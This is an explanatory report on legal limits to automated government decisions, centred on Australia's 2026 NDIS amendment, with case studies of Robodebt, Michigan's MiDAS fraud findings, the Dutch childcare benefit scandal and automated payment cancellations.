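A British minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the benefits department had deployed 58 automations, of which 38 were still active, and that they had handled 44.46 million claims. That total covers every kind of automation, so it doesn't show how many decisions depended on section 2.

By 2024, Australia had 46 legal provisions that delegated decisions to computers, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to a Senate committee from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney. Parliament had added them one Act at a time, many without any safeguards. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated debt scheme, recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework. The government consulted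 on one in late 2024 but had published no outcome by the end of May 2026, when it was asking Parliament for a broader power than any of the 46 provisions gave.

### The Australian disability insurance law

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 774,000 Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. In May 2026 the government introduced a bill that aimed mainly to slow the growth in the scheme's cost, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The automation provisions were in a schedule on governance, after new rules on prices.

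The Australian Government's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains, clause by clause, the provisions that let computer programs act under certain sections of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) Act. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme can arrange for programs to do this, and the law treats whatever they do as the chief executive's own action. The programs can exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the rules. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed software to do these things.

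The bill listed four sections to start with. Three concern claims, payments and maximum prices, and the fourth, section 33, governs what goes into many participants' plans. The government says it wants software to sort supports into groups under one part of section 33, but the bill listed the whole section.

The minister can add any other provision of the NDIS Act by legislative instrument, a kind of regulation that Parliament can disallow. If the provision involves discretion or judgement, the minister must be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Nothing else in that test would stop a minister from adding the sections on who can join the scheme, when the agency can revoke a plan, or how it recovers debts.

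In July, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) said the bill would allow computers to do "some administrative tasks, such as processing claims and payments". This reasonably describes three of the four listed sections, but it doesn't mention section 33, the discretion or the minister's power to extend the list. A participant who read only this fact sheet would not learn that software might one day decide whether she qualifies for the scheme.

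The memorandum gives more detail, stating that the government is already considering automating decisions on whether applicants meet the age and residency requirements, and that a new way of preparing plans will need at least some help from computers.

### Discretion exercised in advance

The Australian Government also maintains that the law does not allow software to deal with "truly discretionary" circumstances. This is consistent with the provision on discretion, despite seeming to contradict it, once it is clear who makes the judgment.

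Before software can take an action that involves judgement, the chief executive has to make a "standard operating procedure instrument". This lists circumstances, any one of which requires a particular answer, such as yes or no. Any other case goes to an official. The government's example is a claim for assistive technology that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and fits the participant's plan. Software could approve such a claim even though the Act calls for a judgement.

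The chief executive exercises the discretion once, for a whole class of people, and the program determines who belongs to it. Bovens and Zouridis described much the same shift in Dutch student grants, where discretion moved to the designers of the system. The Australian version has the advantage of putting the instrument on a public register.

It also has a weakness, because a case can match the list and still be unusual. From 1 December 2026, NDIS claims must arrive within 90 days of the support instead of two years, though the agency can accept a late claim in exceptional circumstances. Suppose a man spends four months in hospital and then claims for a wheelchair repair. The law seems to allow an instrument that treats every claim after 90 days as a refusal, in which case the program will reject his in seconds and he will have to find out how to raise the exception. It also seems to allow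 an instrument that sends any late claim with an explanation to an official, which would give him a fair chance.

The chief executive must also be satisfied that the listed circumstances are "sufficiently objective" for a program to ascertain them. The government's examples all involve fixed rules about costs, dates and lists. But the test depends on what a program can ascertain, and that has changed a great deal. A language model can assess from a doctor's letter whether a patient can manage stairs, though not always correctly. As models improve, a chief executive could treat more questions as objective without any change to the Act.

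### Objections and replies

Brennan and colleagues wanted the bill to rule out automated discretion except where it clearly benefits the person. They pointed out that every example in the original memorandum involved rejecting claims. The revised memorandum includes an example of approving assistive technology, but the law still allows computers to use discretion to reject claims as well as approve them.

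They also objected to the minister's power to add provisions, which could in theory lead to a fully automated NDIS. The government replied that it had listed only sections where it already knew how the whole automated process would work. Other systems were still being designed or depended on agreement with the states. Brennan and colleagues see this as a reason to wait, because they think Parliament shouldn't authorise a system until the government can show that it works.

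The government is right that passing a new Act for each addition would be slow. But a new Act needs a majority to vote for it, whereas an instrument stands unless a majority votes against it. The minister also doesn't have to publish test results first. If the law had required an independent trial before each addition, the instrument would have been a better substitute for an Act.

Another dispute was about who can correct the computer's actions. The chief executive can replace an action with a "correct or preferable" one and backdate the change, to put the person in the position she should have been in. The government says the chief executive can't delegate any of the automation powers because responsibility for automation should rest at the top. Brennan and colleagues argue that this stops ordinary staff from fixing obvious mistakes and makes the chief executive's office a bottleneck.

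A rough calculation supports them. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day. If software decided them all and got one in 10,000 wrong, it would make about 66 mistakes a day. A chief executive who did nothing else for eight hours could spend about seven minutes on each. The law doesn't oblige the chief executive to consider a request for correction.

People can still appeal where the Act allows it, and the chief executive may personally review a decision that a computer made. Brennan and colleagues report that in 2024–25, 73% of cases against the agency at the Administrative Review Tribunal ended with a changed decision. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the agency's overall error rate was probably much lower. But someone who has lost money because a program misread a date should be able to get it back without going to a tribunal.

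The law also requires the chief executive to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that a program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do. If the law already requires the agency to send notice of a decision, the agency must state in the notice that a computer made it. But breaking either duty doesn't make the decision invalid. The government's reason is that one procedural lapse might otherwise cast doubt on thousands of payments. Courts can still overturn a decision for other reasons, such as a misreading of the Act.

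This makes sense for payments, because otherwise people might have to return money when a letter omitted the required notice. It is harder to justify for refusals, because Parliament could have protected payments and still let people have a refusal set aside if it came without the notice.

### From the July amendment to the Act

On 1 July 2026, the House of Representatives agreed to one change to the automation provisions, which requires the chief executive to publish a proposed instrument on the agency's website seven days before making it. The change responded to concerns raised in the Senate inquiry, and it gives participants' organisations a chance to spot a bad rule before it starts. But the agency doesn't have to invite comments or answer them. Parliament can't strike down the instrument, although it can strike down the minister's additions to the list.

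The Senate committee received almost 5,000 submissions, most of them against the bill as it stood, but recommended passing it, The Medical Republic's *NDIS amendments “too far, too fast”* reported. The submissions were about the whole bill, of which automation was a small part. In a dissenting report, the Greens asked for mandatory human oversight of automation, among many other things, according to Ability News.

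The government made further changes in the Senate on 18 August. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists them. None concerns automation, but one improves the process for debts by requiring the agency to tell a participant that she has a debt and why, give her 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover it.

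Parliament passed the bill on 19 August and the Governor-General signed it the next day, according to the NDIS. The automation provisions were due to start a week later. The government's list of Senate changes shows none to these provisions, so the Act very probably allows what the revised memorandum describes, including automated discretion, additions by the minister and correction by the chief executive alone.

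### New Zealand's promise about straightforward decisions

New Zealand passed a welfare law in May 2026 that extends automated decision-making. The New Zealand Government (2026) promised to use automation "where decisions are straightforward and do not require discretion", but the Green Party (2026) warned that the bill enabled automation of "any and all decisions on benefits".

Both could be right, because a statute can allow software to make any benefit decision while ministers promise to use it only for simple ones. A later minister could ignore that promise, so it matters whether the limit on discretion is in the Act, where only Parliament can remove it. Neither side quoted the bill's wording. The Greens' statement on the first reading and the government's on the third have the same date, so the bill seems to have gone through very quickly, leaving outsiders little time to settle the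 question.

The government's statement also includes a note to editors that automated decision-making "is not generative AI". This is reassuring as a promise about current plans, but it has no more legal force than the rest of the statement.

Even a statutory ban on automated discretion would leave room to dispute which decisions involve discretion. Many benefit systems pay less to a claimant who lives with a partner. Whether two people who share a flat are partners is legally a question of fact, so an official has no discretion about it. A ministry could therefore describe the decision as free of discretion and automate it, even though it requires judging what the relationship is like.

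### Laws that limit automation

Germany has one of the clearest limits. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of judgement". German lawyers use "margin of judgement" only for questions on which courts defer to the authority. They usually treat a vague term such as "regular support" as having one right answer that courts can fully review. On that reading, section 35a would let software decide whether the help Nora gets from her sister counts as regular support, even though that is a hard question, but not how much to cut Nora's allowance.

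Germany has separate rules for taxes and social benefits, the areas with the most cases. These rules allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. They don't mention discretion, although a discretionary choice would often be a good reason to involve an official.

The French limit depends on the kind of software. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, ruled that an authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An authority could still use machine learning by training a model, testing it, freezing it and approving each new version. But it must also be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and in a form she can understand, how the system handled her case. With a large neural network, explaining a decision may be much harder than freezing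 the model.

France is also stricter than Australia about notice. A fully automated decision there is void if the authority fails to mention the algorithm.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, including one for decisions that national law authorises with suitable safeguards, so a computer-delegation provision can satisfy Article 22. The article usefully requires the legislature to act openly, but it doesn't reserve any type of government decision for people.

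In 2025 the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act replaced the country's version of Article 22 with a looser one. It generally permits fully automated decisions as long as people can learn about them, comment, contest them and get a human to intervene. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, so decisions about a disability benefit should carry more protection than decisions about a housing allowance. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as "meaningful human involvement". If they define it broadly, many decisions that a person has only lightly checked could fall outside these rules.

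The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that it classes as "high-risk". The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes some systems for visas and asylum, and some that help judges to interpret facts and law. Agencies may use these systems, but the Act requires such things as good data, records and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it applied most of these requirements from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. The list doesn't include ordinary building permits. The Act also doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a system like the one in the Australian examples.

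An agency can get past most of these limits without breaking the law.

| Law | What the limit depends on | How an agency could still automate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, section 35a | Discretion or a margin of judgement | Ask for a fixed rule in place of "may", or have an official sign |
| France, 2018 ruling | Software that revises its own rules | Freeze the model and approve each update |
| EU, Article 22 | Whether a person takes part | Add a reviewer, or obtain a statute with safeguards |
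| UK, 2025 Act | Safeguards and sensitive data | Offer human intervention afterwards |
| EU, AI Act | The use, and whether the software counts as AI | Meet the duties, or use fixed rules |
| Australia, NDIS law | Whether a program can ascertain the facts | Write the judgement down as a list of facts |

Some of these moves are improvements. A fixed rule that Parliament has debated may be fairer than an official's whim, and a frozen model is easier to test than one that keeps changing. Others, such as adding a reviewer who approves every decision, change very little for the claimant.

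### Why it is hard to go back

In theory, the Australian law is easy to reverse, because the chief executive can still take any action personally and the law allows software to make decisions without requiring it. The practical obstacles to reversing it are much greater.

The Australian Government justifies automated claims partly on the ground that the agency can't process 660,000 claims a day by hand. At five minutes each, the work would take 55,000 hours, or more than 7,000 people working full days. But computers already supported a significant number of these claims before the law passed, so the agency's existing dependence on software became a reason to authorise it. This is of little concern for simple payments, since few participants would want to wait for manual processing. The same argument would be more worrying for discretionary decisions, because it supports automation equally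 whether the system decides well or badly.

Staff are also hard to get back. The British benefits department's automations had saved 3.4 million staff hours, roughly what 2,000 full-time employees work in a year. The department may have moved those people to other work, where they would keep some of their skills. If it let them go, it would have to recruit and train others before it could switch off any of the automations. Brennan and colleagues argue that officials who can't depart from a system's output lose professional knowledge and become less able to report problems. An agency with such officials may not notice that it needs to return the work to people.

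A chief executive who drops an expensive system has to explain why she bought it, so money already spent can influence the decision even though it can't be recovered and in principle shouldn't matter. The agency would also have to pay to end contracts, rebuild forms and train people, while the existing system would keep running at little extra expense. An agency can therefore keep a bad system because replacing it would cost the agency more than the system's errors do, even if those errors cost claimants far more.

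Relabelling a decision as an "input" can make it even harder to undo. The NDIS is due to start preparing plans in a new way in April 2027. According to Brennan and colleagues, who drew on consultation papers and press reports, a staff member will interview the participant using a tool called I-CAN, which will then generate a budget. Staff won't be able to change the result and can only ask for a new assessment with different information. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would do the assessments. Australia's tool for aged-care packages already works similarly.

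The consultation papers describe the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan", which means participants couldn't appeal against the assessment itself. Suppose I-CAN produces a budget of A$40,000 and a tribunal thinks the participant needs A$55,000. The tribunal couldn't put A$55,000 in the plan and could only order another assessment, which might produce A$40,000 again.

The label may also remove the safeguards on automation. In the government's view, a program that only assists an official, for example by recommending an outcome, generally needs no special authority. The chief executive then has no duty to publish an instrument or to tell the participant about the computer. Canada's directive on automated decisions avoids this gap by covering software that assists an official's judgement. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of Article 22 in a 2023 case about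 the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when accepting or refusing a customer. A budget that staff can't change would seem to meet that test easily.

Legislatures could make these steps easier to reverse by giving them an end date. The NDIS law already does this with its transitional rules, which lapse after 12 months. The government's memorandum describes no such limit for automation. If each authority to automate a discretionary decision expired after, say, three years, the agency would have to report its error rates to Parliament and ask for a renewal. Parliament could refuse only if people were still able to do the work, so the agency would also have to keep officials deciding a share of the cases.

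## How benefit systems became systems for debts, sanctions and penalties

An agency that pays people by computer already has most of what it needs to collect money from them by computer. It has their income, address and bank details, and can often look up their tax records. It may need to add little more than a new comparison of these records and a letter demanding payment.

### From a mismatch to a debt

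Suppose Nora's agency compares the income she reported with the income on her tax record, a practice called data matching, and finds a difference. It writes to her and gives her two weeks to explain. If she doesn't reply, or if the agency doesn't accept her explanation, it treats the difference as proof that it overpaid her and starts taking money from her wages.

Data matching shows only that two records disagree. Nora may have under-reported her income, but the records might also cover different months, or her employer might have reported a bonus late. An official could phone the employer to find out why, but sending Nora a letter and leaving her to find the cause is much cheaper.

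Someone who says that another person owes them money normally has to prove it. Nora has to prove that she owes nothing, which lawyers call a reversal of the burden of proof. People who apply for a benefit also have to show that they qualify, so this can look normal to an agency. But an applicant knows that she has applied, and if she doesn't reply, she doesn't get the money. A former claimant may not reply because the letter went to a flat she has since left, and she then ends up in debt for money she spent long ago.

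### Robodebt

Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid benefits, began with Australia's 2015 budget. It covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a regulator's summary of the later inquiry. Australia calculated these benefits each fortnight, but the tax office held only annual incomes, so the scheme divided a person's annual income equally among the fortnights.

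Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits. Her annual income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What she earned per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

Suppose her benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 (the real rates and rules were different). She earned nothing while on benefits, so she was due the full A$600. If she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight, she would have been due only A$200. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200, when she actually owes nothing.

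In this example, the tax office has the right annual income, and she truthfully told the benefits agency that she was earning nothing. The error comes from assuming that she earned the same amount all year, which people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to do. Averaging can also miss real overpayments. If she had earned all A$26,000 while on benefits and hidden it, averaging would have shown only half of it.

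The scheme let people correct the figures only if they supplied better ones. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* reported that the judge who later heard a class action noted that the scheme raised debts on averaged income "in the absence of further information" from recipients. People had to look for years-old payslips that the department could have demanded from employers, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Some never answered because of disability or distress.

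The settlement in the Federal Court of Australia case *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) included a declaration that a debt was not valid if it relied solely on income averaging and nothing else suggested that the person had earned a constant amount. The government had asserted such debts against 433,000 people, about 381,000 of whom had paid some or all of the money, roughly A$751 million in total. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of refunds. It also admitted that it had no proper legal basis for at least A$1.7 billion of debts, according to Maurice Blackburn, an Australian law firm.

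JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reported that the commission heard from 115 witnesses and called the Robodebt scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission referred several people for possible civil action or prosecution. It also found that removing people from the process at the outset was a key factor in the harm.

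The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the department continued to raise debts based solely on averaged incomes until November 2019. Tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases during this period, yet the department kept averaging other people's incomes. Caputo's argument that one successful appeal can correct every later case holds only if the agency applies the ruling to its system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) accordingly recommended that the benefits agency tell senior officials about significant tribunal decisions and that the tribunal publish them. It also recommended that agencies open their business rules to independent experts, that they stop collecting debts while people dispute them unless a law expressly says otherwise, and that a six-year limit apply to recovering old debts.

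Robodebt was faulty from the start. The tax records and payment system behind it may have been sound, but that did not justify the new rule connecting them. Testing whether the software followed its specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification required dividing annual income by 26.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan used software to find that people had committed fraud, a more serious accusation than owing money. The state was cutting spending after the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, according to the University of Michigan (2024). The agency commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to run the whole unemployment programme, and the system opened to claimants in October 2013.

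MiDAS compared the benefits people had claimed with the pay their employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't give weekly figures, the system spread the quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, which heard a lawsuit about MiDAS. A person who worked for the first six weeks of a quarter and claimed for the last seven would therefore seem to have worked while claiming.

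According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. She had 10 days to answer online or 14 days by post. If she missed the deadline, the system recorded that she had intentionally deceived the agency. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she also said she hadn't meant to give false information. MiDAS could not determine what anyone had intended, although state law required the misrepresentation to be intentional.

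A claimant had to repay the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. She had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS issued a demand for payment and, if she didn't pay, arranged to intercept her tax refunds. The agency could then take part of her wages.

Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, had stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Almost a year later, the system posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer, and in May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails, but with no open claim she had little reason to expect anything important. An official had opened her case, so the process was not entirely automated, but officials who decided such cases used the same decision rules as the software, including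 the one that treated a failure to answer as fraud.

An earlier questionnaire had told people what would happen if they didn't reply. The new one didn't, and it also left out the facts behind the suspicion. A consulting firm had advised the agency to make the accusation clearer and to have an examiner review the computer's recommendations. It had also advised offering fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud. Staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh, and the firm advised the agency to change this culture, though the reluctance could have been a useful warning.

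In August 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency stopped automatic fraud findings after staff told the director that the system was finding fraud too often. The agency later reviewed the old cases, and *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for people who had not appealed.

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
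| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The University of Michigan repeats an earlier error rate of 93%. Even by the agency's own later count, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings were wrong. Investigators got nearly half of their cases wrong, which was better than the computer did alone, though they may have received different kinds of cases.

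The agency had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from this period through appeals, or about 7% of the total. If it had judged its accuracy by appeals, it would have missed all 44,000 of those errors.

In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. MiDAS may therefore have been reasonably good at spotting overpayments, but this did not help it determine intent. Its designers dealt with intent by treating a failure to respond and certain ticked boxes as admissions of fraud.

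The US Department of Labor told Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in September 2015 that an automated system may not make fraud findings, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The agency's director replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the agency promised to keep having trained staff review every potential fraud case and to delay collection during appeals. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies.

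Michigan agreed in 2022 to settle a separate class action over wrongly seized wages and tax refunds, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). A court approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the lawsuit began.

The agency introduced MiDAS's routine functions and fraud rules together in one new system, and the fraud rules were wrong from the first day. MiDAS therefore had no good record that could have misled the agency into trusting it with fraud cases.

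### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, based on what parents say their childcare will cost, and settles the amount later. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her whole share, officials could demand back the entire year's benefit. A mother who had received €10,000 and could document only €1,700 of her €2,000 share might therefore have to repay the full €10,000.

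Officials could also label a parent as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which made her ineligible for an ordinary repayment plan. Tens of thousands of families were in trouble by the time a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. The committee blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The government resigned the following month.

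Software had a narrower role here than in Michigan. A risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with high scores. One of its inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model flagged some parents more readily than others, but officials made the demands. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until 2019.

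The automatic payments got money to parents quickly, as the legislature wanted. But paying people based on estimates and checking afterwards guaranteed many discrepancies, and the law treated small ones very harshly. The risk model was also discriminatory, but a fair model would have left other families facing the same ruinous debts, because the recovery rule would still have applied to anyone the model selected.

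### Cancelled payments and emptied accounts

Australia started its Targeted Compliance Framework in 2018, while Robodebt was still running. The framework covers job seekers on income support who have to meet requirements such as attending appointments and applying for jobs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that a job seeker can get a demerit each time she fails to meet a requirement without a valid reason. After five demerits, if an official finds that she was capable of meeting her requirements, she enters the "Penalty Zone". There, she loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' payment for the second. The third ends her payment, and she has to reapply and wait four weeks.

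An official decided whether she had a reasonable excuse for the third failure. The law required her to "satisfy" the official that she had one, so the burden of proof was on her. If the official recorded that she had no excuse, the software cancelled her payment immediately.

Until April 2022 this matched the law, under which the department "must" cancel in such a case. Parliament then changed "must" to "may". Officials now had to consider whether cancelling was the right response, for example when someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up later that day. Nobody changed the software or told officials that they now had a choice.

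The department thought the amendment merely described what its staff already did. Its policy team assumed its lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed the policy team understood the new wording. A law already allowed computers to make decisions on the department's behalf, but it didn't make the cancellations lawful, because neither the computer nor the officials had addressed the question Parliament had added.

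The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the department unlawfully cancelled payments 985 times, affecting 964 people, before it paused cancellations in July 2024. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but only 16% of people using the employment service. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reported that the department had draft advice about the legal risk in March 2024 but kept cancelling payments for months, which the Ombudsman described as passing the risk to job seekers.

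By December 2025, 604 people had received a total of about A$873,000, or some A$1,450 each on average. To get more, people who had earlier had to prove their excuses had to find old records showing their losses from the cancellation. The Ombudsman considered this unfair because the agency had made the error.

This failure differed from Robodebt because the cancellation step had followed the law for four years before the law changed. The system had other problems, though. An error that staff found in 2020 had kept an estimated 1,165 people in the Penalty Zone for too long. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte reviewed the system and could not give assurance that its decisions were reliable.

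In New South Wales, most of the debts seem to have been real. The state's revenue office can order a bank to hand over money from the account of someone with an unpaid fine. After the office automated the process, orders rose from 6,905 in the 2010–11 financial year to more than 1.6 million in 2018–19, according to the New South Wales Ombudsman's *The New Machinery of Government* (2021). Some people complained that an order had emptied an account that held their welfare payments.

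The law provided that the office "may" make such an order. A barrister who advised the Ombudsman concluded that the automated process had been unlawful because no official had exercised this discretion. Since then, the office has had an official authorise the orders and has required banks to leave a minimum balance in the account.

Of all these cases, this comes closest to a working system that a government expanded too far. Officials who issue 7,000 orders a year can check what each debtor will live on afterwards. They can't do that for 1.6 million orders a year, or more than 4,000 a day, and the software had no such check. The fines were no less valid than before, but automation had made it so cheap to take money from people's accounts that the office did it more than 200 times as often.

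### Why an accurate test can flag mostly honest people

Robodebt and MiDAS used crude rules, and a well-trained model would probably do better. But even a good model produces many false alarms when fraud is rare.

Suppose an agency tests 1,000,000 claims, of which 2% (the base rate) are fraudulent. The test catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
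| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudulent claims | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,000 | 931,000 | 980,000 |
| All claims | 67,000 | 933,000 | 1,000,000 |

The test classifies 94.9% of all claims correctly, yet 73% of the people it flags are honest. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest claims produces more flags than a high detection rate among the fraudulent ones. Overall accuracy is no help in spotting this problem, because a program that never flagged anybody would classify 98% of claims correctly.

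To make 95% of its flags correct while still catching 90% of the fraud, the agency would have to cut the share of non-fraudulent cases it flags from 5% to about 0.1%. That may not be achievable if the data contain as many late reports and mixed-up records as real registers do.

An agency could instead test only claims that already have some other warning sign. If 20% of a group of 100,000 claims were fraudulent, the same test would produce 18,000 true flags and 4,000 false ones, so 82% would be correct. This is sensible if the warning sign is something the claimant did, such as submitting a forged lease. But an agency that searches for groups with high error rates may use a characteristic such as nationality, as the Dutch tax office did.

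The harm from 49,000 false flags depends on what the agency does with them. If an official looks at each flagged file and closes it when nothing is wrong, many of these people will never know, and others will have to answer some questions. If the agency instead treats silence as fraud and 30% of the honest people don't reply, it will penalise 14,700 of them, even though the test is just as accurate. An agency that moves from choosing whom to check to deciding whom to punish therefore needs a far better test or a better way to resolve the flags.

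### The case for automated enforcement

Governments have to enforce their rules, and enforcement by hand also has serious problems. Officials miss most of what they don't have time to check, and whom they catch can depend on who is on duty. *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the American advisory body ACUS, says that software may help agencies enforce the law more efficiently, accurately and consistently. It notes that many agencies supervise a growing number of firms and products without a matching increase in staff.

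*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a report written for ACUS, gives two examples of software that helps regulators find violations. The US stock-market regulator uses software to look for signs of insider trading in far more trades than people could read. The Environmental Protection Agency worked with the University of Chicago on a model that chose which facilities to inspect under a waste law, and the model improved the detection of violations by 47%. If inspectors had been finding violations at 20 of every 100 sites, an improvement of that size would raise the number to about 29.

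Better targeting can benefit honest people as well as the treasury. An agency can catch the same number of offenders with fewer inspections, so it bothers fewer people who have done nothing wrong.

Software with fixed rules avoids the differences between strict and lenient officials, but this consistency helps only if the rules are right. MiDAS, for example, treated everyone who failed to reply as a fraudster.

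Automated checks may also deter fraud. Someone might risk hiding some income if she expects officials to check one claim in fifty, but not if software compares every claim with a tax record. But deterrence depends on how much worse off people are if they cheat than if they don't. If people who make innocent mistakes face the same penalties as people who lie, honesty offers less protection, and the deterrent is weaker than one would expect from the number of penalties. Karanicolas points out that tax collection relies on most people complying voluntarily, and that they are more willing to do so when they see the authorities as legitimate. If a scandal made people less willing to comply, a tax office could lose more money than its software recovers.

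Recovered money is the benefit that governments cite most often, and the easiest to overstate. Robodebt collected about A$751 million that the government later had to refund, and Michigan was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017. A fair account would count only recovered money that people owed, and subtract what the agency spent on finding it, on appeals and on compensation. It should also include the incorrect payments that the checks prevented, which can be considerable.

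A British trial is a better argument for automation than Robodebt or MiDAS, because its software has much less power. In 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions began testing a machine-learning model that helps choose which claims its staff should review for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. Staff decide what happens to each claim, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. That figure covers the whole review programme, so it doesn't show that the model works, but it does suggest that well-chosen reviews are worth a lot.

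The department could certainly choose better which cases to review. Only 21% of reviews find a payment error, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised the programme. In the other 79%, someone goes through an intrusive check that finds no error. If a model could raise the share to 40%, the department could find the same number of errors with just over half as many reviews.

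The group also says that the department's earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. The department won't publish all the criteria the new model uses, because it thinks fraudsters would exploit them. That concern is reasonable, but without the full criteria a claimant can't tell whether the department chose her for review because of something she did or because she resembles people it caught before. The review could also lead to a debt if she can't find the documents staff ask for, even though the decision that she owes money isn't automated.

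ACUS's list of uses for such software is also limited to monitoring, detecting possible breaches, choosing whom to investigate and gathering evidence, and does not include imposing penalties. A good result in the British trial would support using models to select claims for review, but would not show that they should set debts or penalties. To get a result that outsiders could trust, the department could choose some claims at random, have staff review claims without knowing how they were chosen, and publish how often each selection method finds an error, with separate figures for disabled, older and foreign claimants.

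## Automated decisions in tribunals and courts

When Nora appeals against her repayment demand, the tribunal has at least six jobs to do, from collecting the papers to writing its reasons. Governments use software for parts of most of these jobs, but none of the systems in the table has the legal power to decide an appeal by itself.

| Task | In Nora's appeal | Examples of software in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
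| Intake | Collect her papers and her account | Utah: a chatbot questions people who claim unemployment benefits |
| Finding facts | Were the deposits gifts or loans? | US disability hearings: AI transcribes the testimony |
| Judging credibility | Is her sister telling the truth? | None officially |
| Interpreting law | Does a loan count as "regular support"? | China: software suggests similar past cases |
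| Choosing a remedy | How much must she repay? | US criminal courts: risk scores for bail and sentencing |
| Writing reasons | Explain the result | Nevada: AI drafts rulings on unemployment appeals |

Even intake can affect the result. Utah's chatbot is used for first claims, not appeals. It collects information from the claimant and prepares a summary and timeline for officials, according to Novatio Solutions' *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026), a press release from the supplier. If such a chatbot never asked Nora about her sister, the official might not think to ask either.

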